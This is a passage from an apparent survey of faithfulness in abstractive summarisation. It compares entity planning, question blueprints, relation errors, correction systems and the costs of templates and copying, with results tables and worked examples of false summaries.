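| Filtered | PEGASUS | 0.887 | 4.39 | 0.501 | 3.37 |
| Filtered | FROST | 0.806 | 4.19 | 0.491 | 3.55 |
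| Filtered | FROST with deletion | 0.943 | 4.41 | 0.826 | 3.85 |

Planning alone did not raise entity precision on either set. Deletion more than doubled it on the harder set, from 0.357 to 0.746, but the human score rose only from 3.31 to 3.53. The large gain in precision was almost guaranteed, because deletion and the precision score both check entities against the article. More strikingly, a quarter of the summaries' entities were still missing from the article after deletion. Some of these may be matching errors, but the decoder probably added many of them without planning them.

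The human ratings provide stronger evidence for combining filtering and deletion than for using either alone. On the harder set, FROST with filtered training and deletion scored 3.85, significantly above ordinary FROST (3.31). It also scored significantly above PEGASUS trained on the same filtered data (3.37), so filtering cannot account for the whole improvement. But neither deletion alone (3.31 to 3.53) nor deletion after filtering (3.55 to 3.85) raised the score significantly. On the easier set, no two systems differed significantly. With only 50 articles per set and a strict threshold (p < 0.01), the study could easily have missed a modest effect of deletion.

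The entailment classifier ranked the systems differently than the annotators did. On the easier set, FROST with filtered training and deletion had the highest human score but an entailment score of only 0.533. FROST with full training and deletion had the lowest human score but an entailment score of 0.650. Narayan and colleagues conclude that entailment is unreliable for such articles, contrary to the earlier findings of Maynez and colleagues. However, the differences in human scores on this set could be due to chance, so noise in the ratings might explain the disagreement equally well.

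The remedies lowered ROUGE scores most where they were most useful. On the harder set, deletion lowered FROST's ROUGE-1 from 49.0 to 44.9, because the references there contain entities from outside the source, and guessing them correctly raises the score. On the easier set, the score fell only from 45.1 to 45.0.

The remedies also had little to correct on CNN/DailyMail. Even for articles whose reference summaries contain entities absent from the article, FROST's entity precision was already 0.907 without filtering. Deletion raised it to 0.966 and left the human score unchanged at 4.63.

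### Planning a hospital summary sentence by sentence

When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician has to summarise the stay from dozens of notes. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024), in *SPEER*, trained two open 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and Zephyr, to write these summaries, using records of about 167,000 admissions to a large New York hospital. Choosing the content is hard because the notes for one admission mention 473 distinct medical concepts on average, and only 5.7% of them belong in the summary.

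SPEER makes this choice with a separate classifier. A tagger first finds the medical problems, treatments and tests in the notes and groups mentions with similar meanings, such as "WBC" and "White Blood Cell". The classifier, which has 279 million parameters, then picks the groups the summary should cover. It selected content better than the language models did by themselves, although those models are about 25 times larger.

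Next, a program puts double curly brackets around every mention of the chosen concepts in the notes. The language model lists the bracketed entities for its next sentence on one line, then writes the sentence, and repeats this until the summary is complete. Finally, a program removes the planning lines. Because the brackets are in the notes, each planned entity can be traced to the passage that describes what happened. Nutribullets Hybrid's realiser lacks this connection because it never receives the abstracts.

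Adams and colleagues compared SPEER both with the same models without guidance and with a version that adds a plain list of the chosen entities to the prompt. They tested on about 2,900 admissions from three collections, one from a different hospital. The table gives averages over the collections. Coverage is the share of concepts found in both the reference summary and the notes that the output also mentions. The last column is a score from a model trained to imitate several older faithfulness metrics, and higher is better.

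| Model | Guidance | Entities with no match in the notes | Coverage | Faithfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | None | 12.6% | 33.9% | 0.886 |
| Mistral | Entity list in the prompt | 15.1% | 40.1% | 0.683 |
| Mistral | SPEER | 7.8% | 43.0% | 0.947 |
| Zephyr | None | 13.8% | 38.6% | 0.789 |
| Zephyr | Entity list in the prompt | 13.2% | 41.5% | 0.633 |
| Zephyr | SPEER | 8.4% | 43.9% | 0.907 |

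The plain list improved coverage but lowered the faithfulness score of both models, and with Mistral it also increased the share of unmatched entities. Adams and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the list and neglected the notes. If so, a correct set of entities can make a summary worse when it leads the model to neglect the text that explains how they are related.

A step-by-step comparison using Zephyr on one collection supports this explanation. Moving the entities from a list to brackets in the notes raised the faithfulness score from 0.554 to 0.673 but hardly changed the share of unmatched entities (15.2% to 14.7%). Adding the sentence plans cut that share to 12.2% and left the faithfulness score about the same, at 0.666. The brackets seem to have helped the models use the right context, and the plans seem to have helped them keep to the right names.

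Adding the plans lowered ROUGE-1 from 50.5 to 48.3. Adams and colleagues found that planning reduced the number of stock sentences with no medical entity, such as a statement that the patient understood the instructions. Clinicians often write these sentences, but the notes seldom support them.

Much like FROST's plans, SPEER's guide the model, but the model does not have to follow them. On the same collection, the classifier had not chosen about a quarter of the concepts in SPEER's summaries, and roughly a third of the concepts it had chosen did not appear in the summaries.

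Nobody rated SPEER's summaries by hand, so the results depend on automatic scores with known gaps. One gap is that the synonym groups are loose. In the paper's example, "leukocytosis" (a high white blood cell count) is in the same group as "WBC COUNT", which is a test. A summary could therefore report leukocytosis in a patient with a normal count, and the entity would still match the notes. SPEER also did not improve the faithfulness score in every case. On the older of the two collections from the New York hospital, Mistral's score fell from 1.02 without guidance to 0.872 with SPEER.

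*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024), a thesis that includes this work, describes an earlier study in which experts marked errors in machine-written hospital summaries. The experts found incorrect claims and critical omissions that existing metrics had missed, even though the summaries copied heavily from the notes. The faithfulness score used for SPEER was a response to this problem, but it was still trained using those metrics.

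### Plans made of questions

An entity plan doesn't state how its entities are related. If a plan lists Shelby American, Ford, "1965 to 1968" and "1969 to 1970", the model still has to work out which company built the Shelby Mustang in which years. A question such as "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?", with the answer "Ford", links the company to the years before the model writes the sentence.

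This example comes from *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022). To create plans for training, a program picks out the names and noun phrases in a reference summary and generates a question for each. A question-answering model then answers the questions, and the program drops any question where the model's answer differs from the original name or phrase. It keeps at most one question for each small claim in the summary, preferring answers near the end of the claim, where new information usually comes. For the Mustang summary, this reduces 18 questions to four.

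The researchers tested several ways of using these plans with LongT5, a summariser for long inputs. The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that an entailment classifier accepted.

| System | Answers from web pages | Wikipedia-style introductions | TV episode summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongT5 without a plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Answers only, then the summary | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
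| All questions and answers, then the summary | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| Questions and answers before each sentence | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |

Planning each sentence separately gave the best score on every dataset. The answers-only version, which is the closest to FROST, did worse than no plan on the Wikipedia-style introductions. Adding the questions clearly helped there but made little difference on the other datasets. Scores for TV episodes were very low, partly because characters often reveal the plot indirectly and a classifier may not recognise this as support.

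A plan that contains only answers can leave an entity's role unclear. In an episode of the crime series *CSI*, for example, a man dies after overeating at a restaurant called Aunt Jackpot's Pretzels. With an answers-only plan, the model wrote that the investigation "leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer". The sentence-by-sentence version correctly described it as a restaurant where the man had been eating.

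Users can also edit question plans. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) describes an interface where users can delete question-answer pairs after reading the summary, a manual counterpart to FROST's automatic deletion. Its interactive mode and *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) both use questions without answers. Leaving out the answers allows more kinds of question, because the answer no longer has to be a short phrase in the source, but the plan then contains fewer facts that a program could check.

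### Questions that call for an explanation

Most questions in a blueprint ask who or what, which suits names better than causes. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions to plan the explanations in summaries of scientific papers for general readers. One such summary describes how the cerebellum, a part of the brain, adjusts the timing of movements, then compares it to a coach who gives tips after watching a move.

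A discourse parser, a program that labels how each piece of a text relates to the others, finds such explanations in the reference summaries. GPT-4o then writes the question that each explanation answers, such as how the cerebellum uses feedback to adjust timing. About two-thirds of the questions are how or why questions. The plan contains no answers. In the version called Plan-Output, one model writes the questions and then the summary, as in FROST. In Plan-Input, a separate model writes the questions, and a program adds them to the paper before the summariser reads it.

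All the systems in the table use the same Mistral model. SummaC compares the summary with the paper, while VeriScore measures factuality by checking the summary's claims against outside sources.

| System | SummaC, SciNews | SummaC, eLife | SummaC, PLOS | VeriScore, SciNews | VeriScore, eLife | VeriScore, PLOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No plan | 64.1 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
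| Blueprint, answers only | 72.4 | 60.3 | 62.2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Plan-Output | 72.3 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Plan-Input | 72.4 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Both kinds of plan improved faithfulness by this measure, but the discourse-driven plans were at most about one point ahead of the blueprint. The discourse-driven plans had a clearer advantage in factuality, which matters here because explanations for lay readers often use knowledge from outside the paper. The comparison also used the answers-only blueprint, not the sentence-by-sentence version that was most faithful in the earlier study.

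Liu and colleagues also had three people rate summaries of 15 papers. The raters preferred Plan-Input to the blueprint and to the model without a plan, but they liked human-written summaries best. In one example, the model without a plan wrote that oleic acid had permanently destroyed the protein Musashi-1, when the acid only inhibits it. The planned summaries avoided that mistake, but planning models sometimes made others, such as linking the protein to kidney cancer.

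On SciNews, segments that the parser labels "Explanation" made up 7.9% of Plan-Input's summaries. After the researchers removed the corresponding questions from the plan, the share fell to 2.1%. The model evidently uses the plan, but it can still write explanations that the plan doesn't call for.

### Planning with larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on thousands of examples with plans. A large language model can write a plan on request, but Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found that asking for one can make its summaries less faithful. They tested several kinds of prompt with GPT-4.1 on 100 documents from each of eight datasets. With the planning prompt, the model first noted the document's domain, the summary's goal and style, and the important information.

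The planning prompt averaged around 60 to 62 out of 100 on AlignScore, in the low to middle range of the systems tested, while a plain prompt scored above average. A prompt that had the model write and answer questions before summarising scored in the same range as the planning prompt. On SummaC, the planning prompt and a prompt that had the model first summarise the document in parts formed the lowest-scoring of five groups of methods. The human evaluation did not include the planning prompt, so the evidence against it comes from automatic scores.

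These plans differ from FROST's in ways that could explain the result. They are general notes rather than lists of entities, and no program checked them against the document before the model wrote the summary, so a mistake in the notes could carry over into the text. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) reports better results with more specific plans. A language model writes sentences that highlight the important content of a government report or a meeting. In one version, the model receives these highlights again, along with the document, to revise its summary.

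## False statements built from correct entities

Fixed tokens, placeholders and plans all leave a language model to write the connecting text. The case for fixing entities depends on that text adding nothing false. In two of the examples that researchers published to show what their systems can do, the connecting text does add something false. In a third it appears to, but the statement is correct.

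### Printed outputs compared with the facts

In a summary about the boxer Amir Khan, AutoTemplate wrongly named Khan, instead of Manny Pacquiao, as Floyd Mayweather Jr's opponent on 2 May. Iso took the entity list from the reference summary, so the error cannot be due to a poor choice of entities. The list has "Khan", "Floyd Mayweather Jr" and "Las Vegas" as consecutive entries. The model joined the first two with "is preparing to face" and added "on May 2" after the third.

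Twelve days before Mayweather fought Pacquiao, Akerman (2015) reported in *Manny Pacquiao Fight Targeted by Amir Khan After Looming Floyd Mayweather Battle* that Khan had pursued both men until they agreed to face each other, and that his next opponent was Chris Algieri. BoxingScene described Khan as frustrated in trying to get a Las Vegas fight with Mayweather. A true sentence could have used the same three entities in the same order, such as "Khan had failed to get a fight with Floyd Mayweather Jr in Las Vegas."

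Another sentence in the summary looks wrong because "the Money Man" (Mayweather) has an "interim bout" with Pacquiao before a "long-awaited mega-fight". Mayweather's fight with Pacquiao was itself the mega-fight, and "interim bout" fits Khan's match with Algieri much better. The list required "the Money Man" and "PacMan" at that point, so the model may have put those names into a sentence that was originally about Khan.

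FROST's error occurred in a demonstration that users can change a summary's topic by changing its plan. The article is about Lord Browne, a former head of BP. When Narayan and colleagues supplied the plan "Brent Crude | Unions", FROST attributed a warning about costs to "the former chief executive of the Unions". According to the BBC's *Ex-BP boss Lord Browne*, Browne led BP for 12 years, and the unions were trade unions with safety concerns about job cuts. Both planned entities occur in the article, so the sentence has perfect entity precision. In the article, "Unions" is capitalised only because it starts a sentence, but the capital letter may have led the model to treat it as a company name.

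The third example is FROST's summary of Leahy's move to Walsall. After a program deleted the contract length from the plan, FROST wrote that he had joined "on a free transfer". The BBC's *Luke Leahy* confirms that he moved on a free transfer after his contract expired. The connecting text added a detail that was not in the plan, but FROST could still use the article, which supports it.

The other version, "for an undisclosed fee", is false. All four printed outputs from models trained on filtered data contain this phrase, including one from PEGASUS, which had no plan, so planning and deletion cannot be the cause. The filter may be partly responsible, because it removed training summaries with unsupported entities, and a stock phrase about a fee contains no entity to check.

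### Kinds of error in the connecting text

Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026) call relation errors "relation-level hallucinations" in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*. The table divides these errors further and also covers unsupported details that contain no entity.

| Kind of error | Printed output | What the source or other reporting supports |
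| --- | --- | --- |
| Roles swapped or misassigned | Browne is "the former chief executive of the Unions" | He ran BP |
| Wrong predicate | Khan "is preparing to face" Mayweather | He had tried to get a fight with him |
| Lost negation, hedge or limit | The oil and gas industry is in danger of "going to the wall" | Browne said that "some companies" would |
| Invented cause or purpose | More than 200 climbers have died to clean up the trash | They died trying to climb Mount Everest |
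| Wrong time | Khan's fight is on May 2 | Mayweather and Pacquiao fought that day |
| New detail without an entity | Leahy joined "for an undisclosed fee" | He joined on a free transfer |

The industry example is another FROST summary of the Browne article. The Everest example comes from a system that only copies pieces of its source.

Published schemes classify errors differently. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark that pairs correct summaries with faulty versions, uses seven error types. Predicate, entity and circumstance errors can each be intrinsic or extrinsic, and the seventh type is a coreference error, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. A closed list of source entities would rule out extrinsic entity errors and extrinsic circumstance errors that involve a name or date, but all the other types could still occur.

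*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) merged a dozen overlapping error labels from earlier work into broader categories. Its predicate error category includes mistakes in adverbs closely tied to the verb, so omitting "reportedly" would probably count.

These errors are also hard to notice from the writing alone. Ravichander and colleagues found that modern language models seldom make grammatical errors in summaries, but that wrong predicates and wrong entities are both common sources of hallucination.

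A model can write quite different sentences around the same entities, as one of FROST's results shows. When Narayan and colleagues supplied the reference summary's own entities as the plan, FROST reproduced them almost perfectly on XSum, but ROUGE-2, the overlap in pairs of adjacent words, rose only from 25.1 to 36.5. This result does not measure false claims, since many of the differences will be harmless paraphrases.

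### How a required entity can create a false relation

A free generator can leave out an entity that does not fit its sentence. A system that has to include a set of entities E can choose only among summaries that contain them all. If it kept the free generator's relative preferences among those summaries, the probability of each would become

`p(y | x, y contains E) = p(y | x) / p(summary contains E | x)`

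Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free generator mentions the unions in 10% of its summaries of the Browne article. In 2% of all summaries it reports their safety concerns correctly, and in 8% it falsely connects them to Browne's warning. If the other 90% are faithful, the generator is wrong 8% of the time. Once "Unions" is compulsory, only the 10% remain, and the error rate becomes 80%. The rate rises because the requirement excludes the summaries in which the model was reliable, even though the model is no worse at interpreting the article.

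AutoTemplate and FROST do not calculate this formula. But the lists and plans in their training data always come from the summary the model has to reproduce, so the model is never trained on a list or plan with an entity that does not belong in the summary.

A summary could have included the entities without error by reporting Browne's warning in one clause and the unions' concerns in another. But XSum summaries are one sentence long, which encourages the model to tie everything to a single claim. Combining facts from different source sentences is difficult even when no entities are required. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) examined such sentences from five summarisers and found them mostly grammatical but often unfaithful.

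The Khan example only partly supports the explanation. CTRLsum received the same list and included ten of the 18 entities. It wrote that Khan "has been linked with" a fight with Mayweather in Las Vegas, which agrees with the reporting. So AutoTemplate could have used the three names without inventing a scheduled fight. But CTRLsum stopped before it reached "the Money Man", so it never had to fit that phrase into a sentence.

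Leaving an entity out of a plan can also lead to unsupported claims. When the plan contained only "Brent Crude", FROST wrote that the former boss of "the world's biggest oil company" expected no recovery in the oil price until next year. The BBC article reports that the price had more than halved, but it contains no such forecast and does not rank BP by size. With BP missing from the plan, the model apparently described the company instead of naming it.

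### Fixing the relation as well

One remedy is to fix the relations along with the entities. Fan and colleagues did this in their claim-locked reports, which never reversed the direction of a clinical trial result. The template that fixed only the values did no better than free writing. This is the clearest available measurement of relation errors when the values are fixed, but human annotators supplied the directions, which a summariser has to extract from prose.

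The extraction method of Katwe and colleagues uses a parser to identify each verb with its subject and object, then reduces the words to their dictionary forms. It handles passive sentences and marks negated verbs with "not", so a triple such as (Birch, buy, Acme) keeps the roles and any negation. But it drops words such as "could", so "Khan could face Mayweather" and "Khan will face Mayweather" would produce the same triple. It also skips reporting verbs, so Browne's warning is no longer attributed to Browne. Locking these triples would protect a system against swapping roles, but not against presenting a rumour as fact.

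Katwe and colleagues use the triples to calculate a Relation Hallucination Index, on which higher is better:

`RHI = 1 + (EF + PH) / 2 − (OF + NH + LF + LH) / 4`

The terms compare the triples of the source, the reference and the generated summary. EF rewards relations found in all three. PH rewards relations shared with the reference, even if the source does not contain them. OF penalises relations that the source supports but the reference leaves out. NH covers relations found in neither text, and LF and LH penalise omissions from the reference and the source. The index therefore measures similarity to the reference and coverage as well as faithfulness.

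On 400 articles from XSum and the related dataset XLSum, BART, PEGASUS, T5 and GPT-3.5 scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on the index. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scored 0.77, while a DistilBERT system that failed to produce usable summaries, with a ROUGE-1 of zero, still scored 0.72. The gap between the working system and the broken one is too small for the index to show how many relations are false. None of these systems had fixed entities.

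### Restricting or copying the connecting text

A system could instead require every word the model writes in the gaps to come from the article. The model could not then have written "undisclosed fee" or "biggest", because none of these words appears in the relevant BBC article. But the rule would still allow "Unions, who led BP for 12 years", which uses only the article's words. The word "of" alone is enough to make Browne the former head of the unions. A restricted vocabulary blocks new details but does little to prevent false connections. King and colleagues' decoder, which blocks unsupported tokens, still changed meanings and merged separate entities.

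Copying whole sentences or clauses keeps the relations inside them intact. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) tested how far this keeps a summary faithful. They ran 16 extractive systems on the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and annotators checked the 1,600 summaries for five kinds of problem.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
| --- | --- |
| A pronoun or similar phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
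| A pronoun or similar phrase has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A false connection between copied pieces | 1.1% |
| A connection with one side missing | 10.7% |
| Other misleading selection | 4.9% |

In total, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one problem. Only the problems in the first and third rows make a summary strictly false, and together they affect at most 5% of the summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 27% of BART's summaries on this dataset, though they used different categories. Copying seems to prevent most outright falsehoods, but confusing or misleading summaries remain common.

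The Everest error happened because a system copied pieces smaller than a sentence. It placed "More than 200 climbers have died" before "to clean up the trash". The first piece left out that the climbers died attempting the peak, and the second came from a sentence about an expedition. Copying an article's first three sentences, which keeps their original context, caused the fewest problems of all 16 methods. The shorter the copied pieces are, the more a copying system resembles one that fixes entities.

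### Checking the finished sentence and rewriting it

A checker can also examine the text after the model writes it. *CLIFF* (2021) notes that some entailment scorers score a whole summary, while others score individual grammatical links. The second kind could flag only the link between "chief executive" and "Unions" and pass the rest of the sentence.

Connections between sentences are harder to check. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) found that FactCC, SummaC and a question-based metric called QUAL correlated only weakly with errors in these connections, because they look at one sentence or one question at a time. BARTScore and a metric based on triples were better at detecting these errors but worse at detecting wrong entities. In Khan's case, a checker might not need the source, because the summary has Mayweather facing Khan on May 2 and Pacquiao "next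 month", which should at least raise suspicion.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, describe a system that corrects errors by retrieving evidence sentences and replacing wrong entities with correct ones from the evidence. Replacing "Unions" with "BP" would repair FROST's sentence, but it would also remove an entity that the user had asked for. Swapping entities would not repair the Khan sentence, which needs a different verb and its date removed.

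FactEdit, the system in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, rewrites the sentence instead. It is trained on errors taken from an infilling model's lower-ranked candidates. When the masked phrase is a relation, the infilling model has to write connecting text between fixed entities. The researchers used the candidates ranked fifth to fifteenth, checked 500 of the resulting examples, and found that more than 90% of the replacements were false. This shows that plausible false wordings are easy to find just below the top candidate, but it doesn't measure the error rate of ordinary infilling, which uses the top candidate itself.

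The table compares FactEdit with the corrector from *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020), which learns only from altered entities, numbers, dates and pronouns. It gives scores for BART's summaries before and after correction. Ent-DAE is a classifier that uses the grammatical links between words.

| Version of BART's summaries | FactCC, CNN/DailyMail | Ent-DAE, CNN/DailyMail | FactCC, XSum | Ent-DAE, XSum |
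| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 75.78 | 74.85 | 21.93 | 20.03 |
| Corrected for entities, numbers, dates and pronouns | 49.98 | 74.83 | 7.01 | 20.03 |
| Rewritten by FactEdit | 75.49 | 75.71 | 23.91 | 20.13 |

The entity-focused corrector did not improve either score on either dataset. This fits an argument reported in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* that faithfulness about entities is not the same as faithfulness of the whole summary. But FactEdit's gains here are very small.

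Its results were better on summaries from the FRANK benchmark. On XSum, the average Ent-DAE score rose by 31 points from a very low base. On CNN/DailyMail, the paper reports an average gain of about 11 points, but this matches the average only without the pointer-generator network, whose score fell. Across all five systems, the gain is about 8 points, and the weakest summariser accounts for more than half of it.

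Among summaries whose error was a wrong entity or predicate, the share that Ent-DAE accepted rose by about 8 points on CNN/DailyMail and 13 on XSum. The paper does not separate entity errors from predicate errors, so the gain for predicate errors alone is unknown. In a human check of 20 XSum summaries, FactEdit scored 3.33 out of 5 for factuality and the older corrector scored 3.10. The comparison gives no score for the uncorrected summaries, so it does not show whether either system improved them.

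A corrector can also damage sentences that were already right. Let f be the share of summaries that are false, s the share of false ones that the checker flags, and t the share of true ones that it passes. If rewriting repairs a share r of the flagged false summaries and spoils a share b of the flagged true ones, the false share changes by

`(1 − f) × (1 − t) × b − f × s × r`

This example assumes that s and t are both 0.77, close to the best average balanced accuracy that Tamber and colleagues found, and that rewriting repairs half of the false summaries it receives and spoils a tenth of the correct ones it receives. Rewriting would then reduce the share of false summaries from 20% to about 14%, but increase it from 2% to about 3.5%. Under these assumptions, rewriting helps only when more than about 5.6% of the summaries are false, so the checker has to be more accurate if the summariser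 makes fewer errors.

FactEdit's results show the same tendency. On CNN/DailyMail, the pointer-generator network had the highest Ent-DAE score before correction, 93.14, but its score fell to 90.29 when FactEdit rewrote every summary. When FactEdit rewrote only the summaries that FactCC had flagged, the score fell slightly less, to 90.86. Running the checker again after each rewrite would catch some of the new errors.

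A system could also intervene before the sentence is complete. *PrefixNLI* (2025) aims to detect inconsistencies as soon as they arise, which could stop a model at "chief executive of the" while other continuations are still available. If no continuation passes the check, the system can drop the sentence, which adds no falsehood but leaves out whatever the sentence was meant to cover.

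## What constraint costs in fluency, diversity and coverage

A constraint can make a summary worse without making it less faithful. Sentences may be awkward because a fixed phrase does not fit the grammar around it, and wording may be repetitive because the same few templates are used for every document. The summary may also leave out information that fits no slot, or stay so close to the source's wording that it hardly counts as abstractive.

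Researchers measure awkwardness with human fluency ratings or perplexity, although many use BLEU or ROUGE instead. They measure repetition with the share of unique three-word sequences in a system's outputs, or with Self-BLEU, the average overlap between several summaries of one document. They measure missing information by counting the facts a summary omits.

To measure closeness to the source, a program finds the fragments of the summary that occur word for word in the source. If |f| is the length of a fragment and |y| the length of the summary, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, give two standard formulas:

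`copied share = (1/|y|) × sum of |f|`

`density = (1/|y|) × sum of |f|²`

Papers usually call the copied share "coverage", which is confusing because the word also means how much of the important content a summary includes. In the Acme example, the false summary "Birch bought Acme in 2019 for $3 million" has a copied share of 100% and a density of 3.5. The faithful paraphrase, "Acme paid $3 million for Birch in 2019", scores lower on both, at 88% and 1.9. Copying therefore does not guarantee faithfulness, although the two tend to rise together across many summaries.

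### Templates distilled from a language model

*TempLM* shows what a system loses when it can use only a fixed set of templates. Its task is data-to-text generation, such as describing a restaurant from a table of facts. A fine-tuned BART model first writes descriptions, and a program replaces the values with field names, so that "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant" becomes "NAME is a FOOD restaurant". The program fills each template with data about other restaurants and keeps the templates to which BART assigns the highest average probability. An infilling model rewrites any phrase that suits only some restaurants. For a new restaurant, the system fills in the relevant templates and outputs the result that BART scores as most probable.

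Formally, the aim is to find a set T of at most B templates that maximises

`average over inputs d of [max over t in T of log p(t filled with d | d)]`

Because of the maximum inside the brackets, each input needs only one good template. A second, equally good way to describe the same restaurant does not raise the score, so the objective does not reward variety.

The table compares the system with BART. The errors are wrong or invented values in the restaurant descriptions, averaged over three training runs.

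| Test | BLEU, BART | BLEU, TempLM | Errors, BART | Errors, TempLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurants, 1,090 training examples | 66.2 | 61.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Restaurants, about 42,000 training examples | 67.1 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biographies | 40.8 | 40.3 | – | – |

With little data, the templates removed BART's few errors but scored about five BLEU points lower. With all the data, BART made no such errors either, and the gap grew to almost ten points.

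The templates had a much larger advantage on 54 restaurants with unfamiliar names and places. BART, trained on the smaller dataset, was unfaithful in 83.3% of cases, with sentences such as "Central park is a restaurant that serves thai food". TempLM was never unfaithful. But KGPT, a free generator with pretraining suited to this kind of task, was unfaithful in only 16.6% of cases. Much of BART's unfaithfulness therefore came from a lack of relevant training.

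The templates also left out more information. On the validation set, TempLM omitted at least one value in about 309 descriptions and BART in 182. With the full training data, the figures were 366 and 256. These counts are too high for both systems, because the program treats any unrecognised paraphrase as an omission, and the task does not require every value.

Templates written by people did worse than TempLM's. Ten volunteers each had 30 minutes to write templates for biographies of either writers or spies, and they produced eleven each on average. The table shows BERTScore against the reference biographies.

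| Source of the text | Writers | Spies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One volunteer's templates, on average | 51.3 | 42.2 |
| Five volunteers' templates combined | 54.0 | 48.5 |
| TempLM | 58.8 | 50.8 |
| BART, writing freely | 58.5 | 55.3 |

The volunteers typically read only five to 20 of the roughly 200 available examples, so they had less chance to pick up the dataset's usual phrasing. Their lower scores do not necessarily mean that their sentences read worse. The study's conclusions about fluency are based on similarity to references, because nobody rated any system's fluency by hand.

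Slots can make sentences awkward. In an example from the instructions to the volunteers, a template with separate slots for the article and the nationality produces "Joseph Duch is a Andorran writer", although "an" was one of the available values.

Using more templates restricts the wording less but makes the templates harder for people to inspect. Without the step that discards unsuitable templates, the restaurant system kept about 2,047 instead of 472. BLEU rose from 61.5 to 64.0, but errors returned, at 2.7 per run. Templates taken directly from human-written descriptions produced far more errors, 46.7, because more than a third still contained a value from the original restaurant. The paper acknowledges that the system gives up linguistic diversity for faithfulness, but does not measure how much.

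### When free generation is more repetitive

Nutri-bullets, the earlier system by Shah and colleagues, composes a summary from phrases copied from scientific abstracts. A selector picks the phrases, and a blank language model writes the words between them. The researchers report that its summaries are more diverse and more faithful than freely generated ones.

They tested it on short health summaries from Healthline, with 1,522 training examples, and on longer summaries about food and breast cancer, with only 104. The table shows the share of three-word sequences that are unique, then the entity-pair score also used for Nutribullets Hybrid.

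| System | Unique sequences, Healthline | Unique sequences, breast cancer | Pairs found in input, Healthline | Pairs found in input, breast cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointer-generator | 82% | 70% | 51% | 23% |
| GraphWriter | 31% | 16% | 69% | 0% |
| Transformer | 53% | 76% | 67% | 11% |
| Transformer given the selected phrases | 55% | 81% | 64% | 13% |
| Nutri-bullets | 90% | 91% | 88% | 96% |

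A free generator can be repetitive because it learns the style of the summaries before it learns to use the source. If the source x barely affects its probabilities, then p(y | x) is close to p(y), and beam search finds much the same summary y for every x. GraphWriter's printed outputs on bananas, dark chocolate, whole grains and pears all begin with "The type of insoluble fiber found". For pears, the Transformer wrote that they "may help lower blood pressure by lowering blood pressure". A system that copies phrases avoids this because the phrases differ between sets of abstracts.

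The system in the fourth row of the table received the phrases Nutri-bullets had selected but wrote its summaries freely. It scored almost the same as the ordinary Transformer, which suggests that selecting good content was not enough. The large gains came with the blank language model, which keeps the phrases in the text. That model also had general pretraining on Wikipedia articles, so copying the phrases may not account for the whole difference.

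In Nutri-bullets' output, 91% of the words come from the selected phrases. The output's diversity therefore comes largely from the abstracts, and is a poor measure of how varied the system's own writing is. Copying also causes some awkward sentences. One output, "Pears and fruit to reduce energy consumption and body weight over time", has no main verb. Annotators still gave it an average of 3 out of 4 for fluency, and the full 4 for faithfulness.

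Human ratings support the claim that Nutri-bullets produces better content. On the breast cancer summaries, annotators rated its faithfulness and relevance more than 50% higher than those of the next best baseline. They also found it more informative than the Transformer in 94% of comparisons on breast cancer and 75% on Healthline. But its selector is trained to favour concise phrases without numerical detail, so its summaries are more likely to omit doses and sample sizes.

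### Comparing systems at equal levels of copying

Since copied text is usually faithful, a system can raise its faithfulness score by copying more, without getting better at rephrasing. *FEQA* (2020) observed that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences become more abstractive. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) worked out how much of a system's apparent improvement copying could explain.

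They used Gigaword, which pairs news sentences with headlines, and Wikihow, which pairs paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries. They divided each training set into four groups by how much the reference summaries copied from the source, and trained a separate BART model on each group as a control, with no special method for avoiding errors. Three annotators then judged the models' summaries of 200 articles.

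On Gigaword, the model with the least copying had a copied share of 50% and a faithfulness score of 71.8%. The score rose to 79.5% at a copied share of 61%, 86.7% at 74% and 89.2% at 87%. The curve through these four points shows how much faithfulness ordinary BART gains from copying alone. A better method should score above the curve at its own level of copying.

The table shows that comparison on Gigaword, with the expected score estimated by linear interpolation between neighbouring control models. Loss Truncation removes training examples that the model predicts very poorly. DAE training uses only the words in each reference summary that a classifier labels as supported. The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own method.

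| System | Copied share | Faithfulness | Expected from copying | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
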